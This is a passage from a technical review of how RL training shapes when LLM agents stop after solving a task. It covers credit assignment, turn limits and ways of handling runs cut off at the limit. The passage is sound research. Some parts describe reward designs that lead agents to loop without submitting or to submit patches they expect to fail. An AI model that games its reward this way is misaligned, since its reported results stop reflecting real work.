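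After training, the agent still sometimes kept searching once it had found the answer. In one run it identified the correct answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches. Training also led the agent to give up early more often. On a question about sports statistics, it had retrieved the figures it needed but stopped after 13 searches without doing the calculation. *KARL* suggests that the model may have learned a spurious association between short runs and correct answers.

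For coding agents, the available before-and-after evidence covers the length of whole runs, which became shorter in some cases and longer in others. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a large open-weight model on 1,700 tasks with hidden tests. The reward was the fraction of requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke existing behaviour, with no penalty for steps. The median run fell from 150 to 98 steps on DeepSWE, a benchmark of new features for existing repositories, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. The success rate rose on both.

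*SWE-Master* (2026) reports that its agent tended to submit early after supervised fine-tuning, but that after reinforcement learning its runs clustered near the turn limit, with a peak at 120–140 turns. The extra turns included many more commands and code edits. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) also reports more tool calls per run after reinforcement learning, measured on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, although the agent became more concise on a sizable minority of tasks.

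The same training can lengthen a model's runs on one benchmark and shorten them on another. During the training described in *CodeMidas*, the average run grew from 37.3 to 50.1 turns on SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs reported problems, but fell from 155.1 to 122.8 turns on ProgramBench, where it builds whole programs.

Agents can check their work more often and still finish. *LEGO-RL* (2026) compares 420 runs from the start of training with 420 from the end. The share in which the agent ran the test suite rose from 85.0% to 93.6%, and the share that ended with an explicit finish rose from 88.3% to 91.9%. None of these coding studies reports when a correct patch first appeared, so a shorter run could mean that the agent solved the task faster, did less work afterwards, or both. A longer run could include extra work that was necessary to solve the task.

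## How does credit assignment over many turns treat the turns after success?

A success-only reward arrives once, at the end of a run, but training changes the probability of every turn in it. Credit assignment determines how much of the reward each turn gets. The turns that matter for stopping are those in a solved state, where the agent can either issue its done action or continue working. It can learn to prefer one of these only if the two get different credit.

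### Equal credit for both halves of a run

Suppose a coding agent solves a task at turn 20, spends the next 19 turns on further checks and submits at turn 40. This is one of eight runs on the task, four of which succeed. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each successful run has an advantage of +1. GRPO gives that +1 to all 40 turns, so the edit that fixed the bug gets the same credit as the tenth rerun of a test.

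Several papers treat this as a flaw that teaches agents to waste turns. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) warns that training may mistakenly reinforce redundant actions in successful runs. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that updating all steps alike encourages redundant ones. They are right about the single run above, since the update does make its extra checks more likely. Over many runs, however, the effect on the choice between done and continue averages out.

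### Why the average update is zero

Let p be the chance that the agent submits on any given turn in a solved state, and A the advantage of its run. The update changes the log-odds of submitting by an amount proportional to

(1 − p) × A, if the agent submits

−p × A, if the agent continues

The agent submits with probability p and continues with probability 1 − p, so the average change is

p(1 − p)A − (1 − p)pA = 0

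When p is 10% and A is +1, submitting contributes +0.9 on one turn in ten, and continuing contributes −0.1 on the other nine. These contributions cancel on average because A is the same for both actions, as it must be when the run is certain to earn 1 either way.

The same cancellation happens across whole runs. For example, two runs might both solve the task at turn 11. The first submits at turn 12 and contributes +0.9 in favour of submitting. The second continues for 18 turns and submits at turn 30, which contributes 0.9 − 18 × 0.1 = −0.9. The agent becomes more likely to stop after runs that finish sooner than average and less likely to stop after runs that finish later.

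The remaining effect is sampling noise. A training step that happens to contain several long successes lowers the chance of submitting, and a later step may raise it again. A single run's contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.95 in this example, so the noise is as large as the effect of one immediate submission. If the result is safe and the run will count, the reward doesn't correct any drift that builds up.

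If continuing carried a 4% risk of breaking the result, training would again slightly favour stopping on average, as in the earlier calculation. The zero applies only to solved states. In unsolved states, continuing often leads to success, so training reinforces it there, which may be one source of the general checking habit suggested earlier.

### Tasks the agent has mastered

When all eight runs in a group succeed, the group has no effect on the policy, even if one run submitted right after its correct edit and another submitted 40 turns later.

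Groups in which every attempt succeeds become common as the agent improves. An agent that solves a task 95% of the time will succeed on all eight attempts in a group about 66% of the time, and at a 99% success rate this rises to 92%. The agent could most safely practise stopping sooner on tasks it rarely fails, but these tasks contribute almost nothing to training.

Hard tasks have a larger influence because each successful run has an advantage of +1.73 if two runs in eight succeed, compared with +0.38 if seven do. Most of the random drift in stopping behaviour should therefore come from tasks that the agent usually fails.

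### How averaging changes the weight of a turn

The cancellation also requires a turn to have the same weight in a long run as in a short one, which depends on how the trainer averages over tokens.

*ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of GRPO in which the trainer averages over the tokens within each run and then over the runs. Every run has the same total weight, so each turn of a long run counts for less. Assuming turns of equal length, the 12-turn run above now contributes 0.9/12 = +0.075 and the 30-turn run −0.9/30 = −0.03. The sum is +0.045 in favour of submitting. Per-run averaging therefore favours stopping after success, even though stopping and continuing earn the same reward.

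For failed runs, the same averaging has the opposite effect, because a longer run spreads the penalty over more turns. An agent that submits a wrong answer early gets a larger penalty per turn than one that fails after a long search.

Other trainers divide by the total number of tokens in all runs, as *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does when training search agents. Each token then has the same weight however long its run is, and the average update in a solved state returns to almost exactly zero.

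A run's length can also affect the advantage. According to *TAPO* (2026), recent methods usually treat each step of a run as an independent training sample with the run's advantage. If the trainer also computes the mean and standard deviation over turns, each run counts once per turn, so longer runs have more weight. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses this turn-weighted normalisation.

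Consider a group with one 30-turn success and one 10-turn failure. Counting each run once gives a mean reward of 0.5 and advantages of +1 and −1. Counting each turn once gives

mean = (30 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 40 = 0.75

standard deviation = √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433

advantage of the success = (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58

advantage of the failure = (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73

The table shows how much weight each turn and each run then has in the update, again with turns of equal length.

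| Advantage and averaging | Each turn of the success | Each turn of the failure | Whole success | Whole failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-weighted advantage, per-run averaging | +0.017 | −0.050 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Run-weighted advantage, per-token averaging | +0.025 | −0.025 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Turn-weighted advantage, per-token averaging | +0.014 | −0.043 | +0.43 | −0.43 |

Suppose the successful run had solved the task by turn 9 and could have submitted at turn 10. If it had, both runs would have lasted 10 turns, and the turn-weighted advantages would have been +1 and −1. The 20 extra turns reduce the credit for every turn of the success, including the decisive edit, and increase the penalty for every turn of the failure, although neither result has changed. Since a shorter success gets a larger advantage, turn-weighted normalisation also slightly favours submitting.

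None of these schemes helps when every run in a group succeeds. Every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 however the trainer weights the runs, and every advantage is zero.

Length weighting can also discourage tool use in general. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to solve mathematics problems with a code tool. Its failed runs contained more tool calls than its successful ones, partly because the model often retried after an error. In 73.6% of training batches, the net credit for tool calls was positive when each run had equal weight but negative under per-token averaging.

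Most of an agent's work after success is tool calls, so this negative credit might shorten it, but it would also discourage the calls needed to solve the task. In that training run, the share of episodes with tool use stayed broadly stable while a growing share of the calls failed to execute, so the negative credit did not visibly improve when the agent stopped.

### What a critic sees in a solved state

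A critic allows the trainer to score turns separately. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, apply Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that uses a critic, to whole turns instead of single tokens. If V is the critic's prediction, the basic credit is

for a turn that continues the run: γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

for the last turn: reward − V(current state)

The full method also mixes in credit from later turns. In the earlier example, with γ at 1, an edit that raised the prediction from 0.60 to 0.75 earned +0.15. Suppose a passing test then raises the prediction to 0.97, so the test earns +0.22. If the agent reruns the test for 20 turns, the prediction stays at 0.97 and each rerun earns zero. The final submission earns 1 − 0.97 = +0.03.

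This improves on GRPO in one respect, because idle turns no longer share the credit for the edit, but the submission also gets almost no credit. A critic that predicts success measures progress towards it, and once the task is solved there is no progress left to make. As the prediction approaches 1, the credit for either stopping or continuing approaches zero.

The problem applies to any method that assigns credit based on changes in predicted success. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes one in which a critic estimates the probability of completing the task from each point in the run. *CaPtain* (2026) reports that, for robot agents trained with this kind of critic, missed finishes rose to about 20% when there was no separate penalty for turns after success.

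When the agent cannot be sure that it has succeeded, a critic gives most of its checks a little credit but penalises those that find a fault. The agent in the earlier example is 95% sure of its result and would normally submit at this point. If it checks instead, 98.5% of the time it finds no fault, which raises an accurate critic's prediction of success to about 96.4% and gives the check a credit of roughly +0.014. In the other 1.5% of cases it finds a fault, the prediction drops to 50% and the check receives −0.45.

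The average of these is +0.0075, exactly the gain from checking. But the update penalises the check in the one case where it was useful, and rewards it slightly whenever it found nothing. This evens out over enough runs, but a small batch with no faults contains only the small rewards for checking.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid a critic by comparing different actions that the agent took in the same situation. Their method, GiGPO, works in four steps:

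1. It computes the usual advantage for each run in the group.
2. It searches all the runs for environment states that occur more than once, and collects the actions taken from each.
3. It gives each action the discounted return from that turn onwards, and compares this with the average for the same state.
4. It adds the result, multiplied by a weight, to the run's advantage.

The paper's example is a search on WebShop. In one run, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the results page, opens the right product and succeeds. In another, it moves to the next page of results and fails. All three clicks start from the same results page. The click on the right product gets the highest return, the click on the wrong product gets a lower one because of discounting, and the click to the next page gets zero. Without discounting, the first two would tie, since both belong to the successful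 run.

The same arithmetic applies to a solved coding task. Suppose two runs reach the same screen of passing tests. One submits immediately, while the other reruns the tests, gets the same screen and then submits. GiGPO then compares three actions taken from that screen: two submissions and one rerun.

If γ is 1, all three returns are 1 and the comparison gives zero. If γ is 0.95, each submission returns 1 and the rerun returns 0.95. The average is 0.983, so each submission gets +0.017 and the rerun gets −0.033. Feng and colleagues allow dividing these values by the standard deviation, which here would enlarge them to +0.71 and −1.41.

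GiGPO can therefore distinguish stopping from continuing, but only through the discount factor, which has effects similar to those of step costs. With a discount, it can do so even when every run in the group succeeds, because comparing submitting with rerunning still gives a nonzero advantage when each run's overall advantage is zero.

The method depends on finding identical states. Rerunning a test on unchanged code may produce one, but reading a new file or writing a new test script usually does not. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a state that occurs only once has nothing to be compared with. It replaces exact matching with an average over all runs on the task, weighted by how similar the text of the states is. This risks comparing a solved state with unsolved ones that look much the same, because a correct and an incorrect patch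 can differ by a single line.

### Passing credit backwards through the run

*GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also groups identical states, but replaces the critic's estimate of a state's value with the average discounted return from that state. The trainer then calculates how much each turn changed the value, and passes part of each turn's credit back to the turn before it. With γ at 0.95 and a second factor λ at 0.8, a turn receives 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of the next turn's credit.

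In the coding example, the state with the passing tests has a value of 0.983. A submission earns a credit of 1 − 0.983 = +0.017. The rerun leads back to the same state one turn later, so its own credit is 0.95 × 0.983 − 0.983 = −0.049. It also receives 76% of the credit for the submission that follows, which brings its total to about −0.037. The trainer then standardises the credit across the group, which keeps the submission ranked above the rerun.

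GAGPO therefore gives the submission a higher advantage than the rerun, again because of the discount. When γ is 1, the solved state has a value of 1 and both actions have an advantage of zero, as they do with a critic.

Unlike GiGPO, GAGPO doesn't add the run's overall advantage to every turn. When Zhu and colleagues added it, the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 93.5% to 88.2% on ALFWorld and from 78.1% to 70.1% on WebShop. They conclude that adding the same value to every turn weakens the distinction between turns. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which uniform credit adds noise to choices that don't affect the outcome.

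Setting γ to 1 lowered the success rate on ALFWorld further, to 82.7%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to greater estimation noise over long runs. The result is not evidence about turns after success, because their ALFWorld episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds.

### Marking which turns made progress

*ProAS* compares a run with a graph of states and actions from successful runs, excluding errors and pointless self-loops. An action counts as reasonable if it follows a link in this graph. In runs with a positive advantage, the trainer sets the credit for unreasonable actions to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In runs with a negative advantage, it penalises an action more heavily if many later turns also failed to make progress.

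This could produce a preference for stopping if, in a solved state, the graph contains the done action but not the agent's extra work. Submitting then keeps the advantage A and continuing gets zero, so the average change in the log-odds of submitting is p(1 − p)A instead of zero. With p at 10% and A at +1, the change is +0.09 per turn.

Two features of the method weaken the effect. The test for reasonable actions doesn't exclude valid but redundant loops, which keep their full credit. The graph also grows during training as new successful runs add their states and actions, so later versions could include harmless extra work that an agent did after success. The effect disappears when every run succeeds, because A is then zero.

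In successful GRPO runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ding and colleagues found that 41.6% of actions on ALFWorld and 39.6% on WebShop were unreasonable. Such actions can make success less likely when they come before it. In one test, they sampled 50 continuations from the same ALFWorld state, with and without four unreasonable steps in the agent's history. The success rate was 58% with those steps and 82% without them. The test used a single run, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

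Withholding credit from unreasonable actions in successful runs, while leaving failed runs unchanged, raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 70.3% to 83.3%. The full method reached 87.0%. This is good evidence that giving every action in a run the same credit hurts the search for a solution. However, both test environments end the episode when the agent succeeds or makes a purchase, so the results cannot show whether the method shortens work after success.

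*TrajEvolve* tests which steps in a successful run were redundant. The trainer removes a step, along with any later steps that become impossible without it, and replays the rest. If the run still succeeds, the step was redundant. The trainer lowers the run's reward in proportion to the share of redundant steps and adds 0.5 to the advantage of each necessary step.

In a coding run, this method would catch a needless edit after success, since the patch would pass without it. It would also give different rewards to two successful runs if one contained more redundant steps, so a group in which every run succeeded could still provide a training signal. But Wen and colleagues apply the replay only to actions that change the environment. They label actions that only gather information as necessary by default, because removing them never changes the result. Reading files and rerunning tests would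 therefore earn the same bonus as submitting, even though such actions make up much of what Cim and colleagues observed after the first correct patch.

Other methods treat the final action differently. *TRIAGE* (2026) labels parts of a run by their role. It counts submitting the correct answer as progress and repeated inspection after the relevant information is known as regression, even in a successful run. This directly distinguishes stopping from continuing, as long as the labels correctly reflect what the agent already knew.

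In *Self-Credit*, the agent cites the earlier turns that supplied critical evidence. In successful runs, the trainer increases the credit for cited turns, and it always treats the final answer as cited. If an advantage of +1 becomes +1.5 for the answer and stays at +1 for an uncited search, the average update favours answering. How strongly it does so depends on which searches the agent cites, and this preference also disappears when every run in the group succeeds.

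*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a separate model to estimate whether each step made progress. In an ALFWorld group where all eight runs failed, the model gave high scores to steps such as opening the fridge and scores near zero to attempts that did nothing. A scorer like this could also withhold credit from idle turns after success, but it might not reward the done action, because declaring a finished task complete doesn't advance the task.

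### Measured effects on run length

Wen and colleagues measured the average length of successful runs under five training methods. Failed runs often continue to the turn limit, so including them can inflate the average.

| Training method | How it assigns credit | ALFWorld (steps per success) | WebShop (steps per success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic | 10.63 | 8.61 |
| RLOO | One advantage per run | 10.06 | 7.11 |
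| GRPO | One advantage per run | 11.26 | 12.61 |
| GiGPO | Run advantage plus comparison of identical states | 8.76 | 5.33 |
| TrajEvolve | Run advantage plus labels for redundant steps | 7.91 | 5.15 |

The two methods that assign credit more finely had the shortest runs in both environments. On WebShop, GiGPO's successful runs were less than half as long as GRPO's. But uniform credit alone cannot explain why GRPO's runs were so long. RLOO also gives every turn of a run the same credit and differs from GRPO mainly in its baseline, yet its successful runs were 5.5 steps shorter. The methods with finer credit also solved more tasks, so the average lengths cover different sets of successful runs.

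Zhu and colleagues likewise report shorter episodes with GAGPO than with GiGPO or GRPO, especially on ALFWorld. Their averages include failed runs, so part of the reduction comes from the higher success rate. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* shows two ALFWorld tasks that its agent solved in nine steps each, while agents trained with GRPO and GiGPO used all 50.

In ALFWorld, every step saved in a successful run came before success. WebShop is slightly closer to a test of stopping, because an agent that has the right product open can still delay buying it. The step counts don't distinguish that delay from the time spent finding the product.

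## What does an agent learn from being cut off at a limit?

The credit schemes above start from a reward for the whole run. A run that hits its limit on turns, tokens or time often has no obvious reward, because the agent was still working and never submitted a result. The designer has to choose the reward, and that choice affects whether the agent learns to submit in time and how sure it needs to be before it submits.

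### Endings and cut-offs in value learning

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues studied this problem in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using agents that control simulated robots or move around grids. In some tasks, the time limit is part of the problem, and the agent should do as well as it can in the time allowed. Other tasks could continue indefinitely, and the limit exists only so that training can restart from varied situations.

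Many of these agents have a critic, which learns by comparing its prediction for the current state with a target calculated one step later. For tasks that could continue, Pardo and colleagues use the following rule, where r is the reward for the step and V(next state) is the critic's prediction for the state that follows:

target at a termination = r

target at every other step, including a time-out = r + γ × V(next state)

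Some researchers argue that treating a time-out as a termination is a common mistake. The critic then learns to predict no reward after the limit, even though the agent could have earned more if the run had continued.

Suppose a coding agent reaches its turn limit with a half-finished repair, and the critic estimates a 70% chance that it would eventually pass the tests. If the trainer treats the limit as a termination with a reward of 0, the last turn gets a credit of 0 − 0.70 = −0.70. If the trainer treats it as a truncation, with γ at 1 and the prediction unchanged, the credit is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0, so running out of time doesn't lower the agent's credit.

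Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a fixed number of laps as fast as possible. If the end of the last lap is a termination, the agent should plan for only those laps, and it loses nothing if it is about to crash just past the finish line. If the end is a truncation, the agent should drive as if the race went on, so it drives more safely near the end and gives up some reward within the race.

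Both kinds of behaviour appeared when Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. A robot trained on 300-step episodes, with the remaining time as an input, learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This gained it distance, and the episode ended before the fall could reduce its reward. A robot trained with the time-out rule on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

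The time-out rule can cause trouble for an agent that earns credit only by submitting. Suppose the agent has solved its task but reruns the same tests until the limit. Each target is then the critic's own prediction for an identical state, multiplied by the discount γ. If γ is 1, a prediction of 1 stays at 1 even if the agent never submits. If γ is 0.99, each target is 1% below the prediction, so repeated updates bring the prediction down towards 0. Pardo and colleagues require a discount below 1 for tasks without a limit, but it matters here too.

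### Telling the agent how much time is left

Pardo and colleagues argue that an agent needs to know the remaining time when the limit is part of the task. In one of their examples, an agent receives a reward of 0 for each step it waits. It can jump once for a reward of 1, but every step after that gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent that cannot tell how much time is left cannot do better than never jumping.

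Another test used a grid with three steps per episode. Reaching one corner earned a reward of 50, reaching the opposite corner earned 20, and each move carried a penalty of 1. An agent without a clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent with a clock stayed where it was when it couldn't reach a goal in time. With the time-out rule, the agent learned to head for the goal worth 50, which is the right behaviour if the limit exists only during training.

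If the limit never changes, an agent can work out how much time is left from how much has passed. A language-model agent can often tell how much has passed because its earlier turns are in its context. But many trainers change the limit during training, and then an agent at turn 14 cannot tell from its history whether it has one turn left or 36. Limits on tokens or clock time are even harder for it to track.

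*SWE-Master* solves this by adding a line to every environment reply that gives the current step, the maximum and the number of steps remaining. An agent that knows how many steps remain can submit in time, but it can also put off submitting until the last turn.

### Four treatments of a cut-off run

The time-out rule needs a critic. GRPO has none, so a GRPO trainer has to give the unfinished run a reward or leave it out of the update. Four treatments are possible:

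- **Score it 0**, the same as a wrong submission.
- **Penalise it** with a reward below 0.
- **Mask it.** The run counts as 0 in the group's mean and standard deviation, but its tokens don't enter the update.
- **Drop it** before calculating the mean and standard deviation.

A group of eight runs on one task might have three successes, three wrong submissions and two cut-offs. If cut-offs score 0, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. If the trainer drops them, the mean and standard deviation of the remaining three successes and three failures are both 0.5. The table uses −1 as the penalty.

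| Treatment of the two cut-offs | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a wrong submission | Advantage of a cut-off | Submitting beats running out of time if the chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | above 0 |
| Penalise (−1) | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 | anything, even 0 |
| Mask | +1.29 | −0.77 | no update | above 37.5% |
| Drop | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update | above 50% |

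The last column compares submitting now with continuing until the limit, assuming one agent's choice doesn't change the group's statistics. Under masking, a submission with a chance q of success has an expected advantage of 1.29q − 0.77(1 − q), while a cut-off contributes nothing. Submitting and being cut off are equal when q is 0.375, the group's average reward.

Scoring cut-offs 0 gives the agent a reason to submit any patch that might pass and no reason to hold back a doubtful one. Golubev and colleagues likewise criticise success-only rewards for encouraging an agent to submit even when a solution is unlikely. A penalty for cut-offs strengthens this incentive. In the example, submitting a patch that the agent knows is wrong scores −0.16, while running out of time scores −1.44. The penalty should therefore reduce missed finishes, but it may increase false finishes.

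The length penalty that Golubev and colleagues used starts after turn 10 and grows steadily to −1 at the maximum number of turns, so an unsuccessful run that reaches the limit scores −1. A success on the last permitted turn scores 0, the same as a wrong patch submitted within ten turns.

When Golubev and colleagues doubled the limit from 40 to 80 turns, they still started the penalty at turn 10. A success at turn 40 then scored 0.57 instead of 0. The smaller penalty per turn may therefore partly explain the longer runs they saw in the second stage.

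Masking a cut-off run has the same effect on the update as giving it the group's average reward, so an agent with a worse-than-average patch does better by running out of time than by submitting it. In ordinary GRPO the eight advantages add up to zero, but with the two cut-off runs masked the other six add up to +1.55, so the update reinforces submitted runs more than it discourages them.

Dropping cut-offs raises the threshold further and removes the signal from some groups. Suppose six of the eight runs succeed and the other two hit the limit. If cut-offs score 0, each success gets +0.58 and each cut-off −1.73. If the trainer masks the cut-offs, each success still gets +0.58. If it drops them, all six remaining runs have the same reward, so the group has no effect on training. The agent then learns nothing about finishing on time from tasks where its only fault was hitting the limit.

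An agent that is 95% sure of its result should submit under all four treatments. Its expected advantage from submitting is +1.19 with masking and +0.90 with dropping. But an agent stuck in a loop may never try submitting, and so never receive this credit. Every turn of the loop gets a negative advantage if cut-offs stay in the update, but no penalty if the trainer masks or drops them.

### The disagreement over masking

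Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) presents a coding agent trained from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone. According to the release page, *DeepSWE Preview*, the trainer masked runs that reached the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute time-out. The agent solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt. Golubev and colleagues report 23.0% for Qwen3-32B before training, so masking is compatible with a large improvement.

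According to *SWE-Master*, DeepSWE used masking to make training more stable. Golubev and colleagues say the usual motive is to reduce noise in the reward. A cut-off can be a noisy signal because whether a run hits a 20-minute time-out may depend on how busy the servers were or how slowly a test suite ran. A score of 0 would penalise every turn of a run that might have succeeded with more time.

Golubev and colleagues nevertheless advise caution about masking or discarding overlong runs. In their training, these runs often came from an agent stuck in a repetitive loop. Removing them takes away the negative examples of looping, so the agent doesn't learn to break out, and loops can become more frequent. The runs used for training are also no longer a fair sample of what the current policy does. Golubev and colleagues present this as a lesson from their own work, but they show no comparison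 of training with and without masking.

*SWE-Master* does include such a comparison. Its 32-billion-parameter agent first learned to imitate stronger models from about 60,000 examples, then trained by reinforcement learning with limits of 150 turns, 108,000 tokens and 90 minutes. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of runs hit a limit because the agent kept writing and changing tests without submitting its patch. When the researchers later tested the patches from these runs, 24.3% were correct. So in about 5% of all runs, the agent had written a correct patch but hit a limit before submitting it.

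With DeepSWE's masking, the average reward fell continuously and training eventually collapsed. The researchers replaced masking with a forced submission. When a run hits a limit, the environment now tests the repository as it stands:

reward = 1 if the agent submits and the patch passes

reward = 0.5 if the run hits a limit and the patch passes

reward = 0 if the patch fails

The trainer keeps cut-off runs in the update and masks only runs that fail because of the infrastructure, such as a container that doesn't start. With this design, the reward rose steadily and the runs became longer. On SWE-bench Verified, the average run grew from 94 turns after imitation learning to 111 after reinforcement learning, and the success rate rose from 57.8% to 61.4%.

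*SWE-Master* samples four runs per task and calculates each run's advantage as its reward minus the average reward of the other three, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table shows the advantage of a run that has solved the task for each number of other runs that submitted a correct patch, assuming the rest scored 0.

| Correct submissions among the other three | Solved run that submits | Solved run that hits the limit |
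|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 1 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| 2 | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.50 |

Submitting is always worth 0.5 more than running out of time. But on hard tasks, a solved run that never submits still has a positive advantage, so the update reinforces its loops along with its correct edit. On easy tasks its advantage is negative, so the half credit discourages failing to submit more strongly as the agent improves.

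The half credit doesn't discourage the agent from using nearly all its turns. A submission on turn 149 earns the same reward as one on turn 40, and the agent can see how many turns remain. This fits the cluster of runs at 120–140 turns mentioned earlier, but *SWE-Master* has no comparison showing whether the reward or the turn counter caused it.

The comparison also cannot show that masking alone caused the collapse, because the new design both put cut-off runs back into the update and gave some of them a reward of 0.5 instead of 0. Elsewhere, *SWE-Master* attributes the collapse to the zero rewards, which failed to reinforce useful work in runs without a submission. A third training run, with cut-offs scored 0 and left in the update, would help separate the two explanations.

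The three coding projects differ in several other ways.

| | DeepSWE | Golubev and colleagues | *SWE-Master* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | No imitation stage | Imitation of the model's own successful runs | Imitation of stronger models |
| Model size | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion | 32 billion |
| Turn limit | A maximum number of steps | 40, then 80 | 150 |
| Cut-off runs | Masked | Length penalty, reaching −1 | Half credit if the patch passes |
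| Reported effect | Large gain, no collapse | Large gain; warning against masking | Collapse with masking, steady gain with half credit |

*SWE-Master* attributes the different results to the starting model and the data. DeepSWE trained a model that had not first learned by imitation, and used R2E-Gym, a collection of relatively simple coding tasks, whereas *SWE-Master* started from an agent that had imitated long runs on more varied tasks. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The advantage formula is unlikely to be the cause, because both projects compare each run with the others in its group and divide by a fixed maximum length rather than by the run's own length.

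The share of runs that hit the limit may matter more. If cut-offs count as 0, then

average reward = share of runs submitted × success rate of submitted runs

Masking can make an agent more reluctant to submit doubtful patches, which can lower its average reward even if the patches it submits improve. Suppose an agent submits 80% of its runs and 45% of those succeed, for an average reward of 0.36. If masking leads it to submit only 55% of its runs and 55% of those succeed, the average reward falls to about 0.30. An agent that already tends to test without submitting would be most at risk. This explanation is conjecture, because *SWE-Master* plots turns, reward and entropy (a measure of how varied the model's outputs are) for the two designs, but not the share of runs that hit a limit.

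*SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses masking, although the main fault of its search agents was that they often answered after too few searches. About 10–15% of runs ended without a valid answer because they exceeded a limit. The trainer kept these runs in the group statistics but masked them.

The method beat earlier research agents by up to 6.0% with an 8-billion-parameter model, but Zeng and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to imitation data with longer and more varied searches. An agent that answers too soon has less need for a penalty for running out of time, and the higher threshold for submitting could even help it. Their main results don't isolate the effect of masking, so they don't show whether it does.

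### How long should the limit be?

How cut-offs are treated matters less when few runs reach the limit. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained separate 7-billion-parameter models with limits from 10 to 80 turns. They used AppWorld and BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn function calls, and scored unfinished runs 0.

On AppWorld, the score rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 turns to about 60% with a limit of 30, and stayed in the same range up to a limit of 60. On BFCL, the score was roughly level for limits from 20 to 50 turns. These scores count the best of eight attempts, which can hide a loss of reliability. On BFCL, training with a limit of 50 turns was unstable, and the average success rate over eight attempts was 60.4%, compared with 66.9% for a limit of 15.

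An alternative is to start with a short limit and lengthen it during training. ScalingInter raises the limit by a fixed amount per training step, from 10 to 50 turns in this comparison. TTI raises it in stages, from 15 to 20, 30 and 50. TTI comes from *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study of web-navigation agents. Zhang and colleagues summarise that study as finding that an agent with a fixed limit of 30 wasted steps early in training and did worse than it did with a shorter limit.

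A short limit could also teach an agent to submit too soon. Suppose an agent at turn 14 is 60% sure of its patch. One more check, with the same chances of finding and fixing a bug as in the earlier example, would raise its chance of success by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. The check is worth making if the limit is 50 turns, but if the limit is 15, the agent doesn't have time to both check and submit, so it should submit without checking.

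If the agent doesn't know the limit, it can't tell these two situations apart. Training under the short limit would reinforce submitting at 60%, and the agent might keep doing so after the limit rises. The same problem arose in Pardo and colleagues' grid, where an agent without a clock chose the same action whether or not it had time to reach the goal. How long the habit would last would have to be tested. Early stopping can also have other causes. Zeng and colleagues attribute their search agents' early answers to a weak starting policy.

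*Elastic Horizon* sets the limit from the agent's own successful runs. It stores the lengths of the latest 100 successes and finds their 90th percentile, the length that 90% of them don't exceed. It then adds 10 turns and moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards the result:

new limit = 0.9 × current limit + 0.1 × (90th percentile + 10)

Suppose the limit is 50 turns and the 90th percentile is 22. The target is 32, so the next limit is 48.2. If the percentile stays the same, the limit falls to about 38 after ten updates. Unlike the two curricula, this method can lower the limit as well as raise it. In tests starting from 10 and 50 turns, the limit settled within the plateau both times.

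The table gives average success rates over eight attempts per task.

| Limit during training | AppWorld, 7B model | BFCL, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| TTI | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| ScalingInter | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| *Elastic Horizon* | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

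*Elastic Horizon* had the highest average in every column, beating the next-best method by 2.2 to 10.3 points. On AppWorld with the larger model, it also used 25% fewer tokens per training step than the fixed limit of 50 did at its mid-training peak. The two curricula were less consistent. TTI beat both fixed limits on AppWorld with the smaller model, but did worse than both on BFCL.

A limit based on the length of successful runs includes any turns the agent took after solving the task. If an agent solves a task at turn 12 and submits at turn 22, the trainer records a length of 22. If the agent started submitting at turn 32 instead, the recorded lengths would rise, and so would the limit. The extra 10 turns also leave most successful runs well short of the limit. The method can therefore remove turns the agent rarely uses, but it puts little pressure on an agent that regularly submits late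 to stop sooner.

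## How do step costs and discounting change the decision to stop?

A turn limit does not penalise an agent for the turns it takes before reaching the limit. To encourage the agent to submit sooner after solving its task, a designer can make every extra turn lower the return, either by subtracting a step cost or by discounting the final reward.

### The break-even rule

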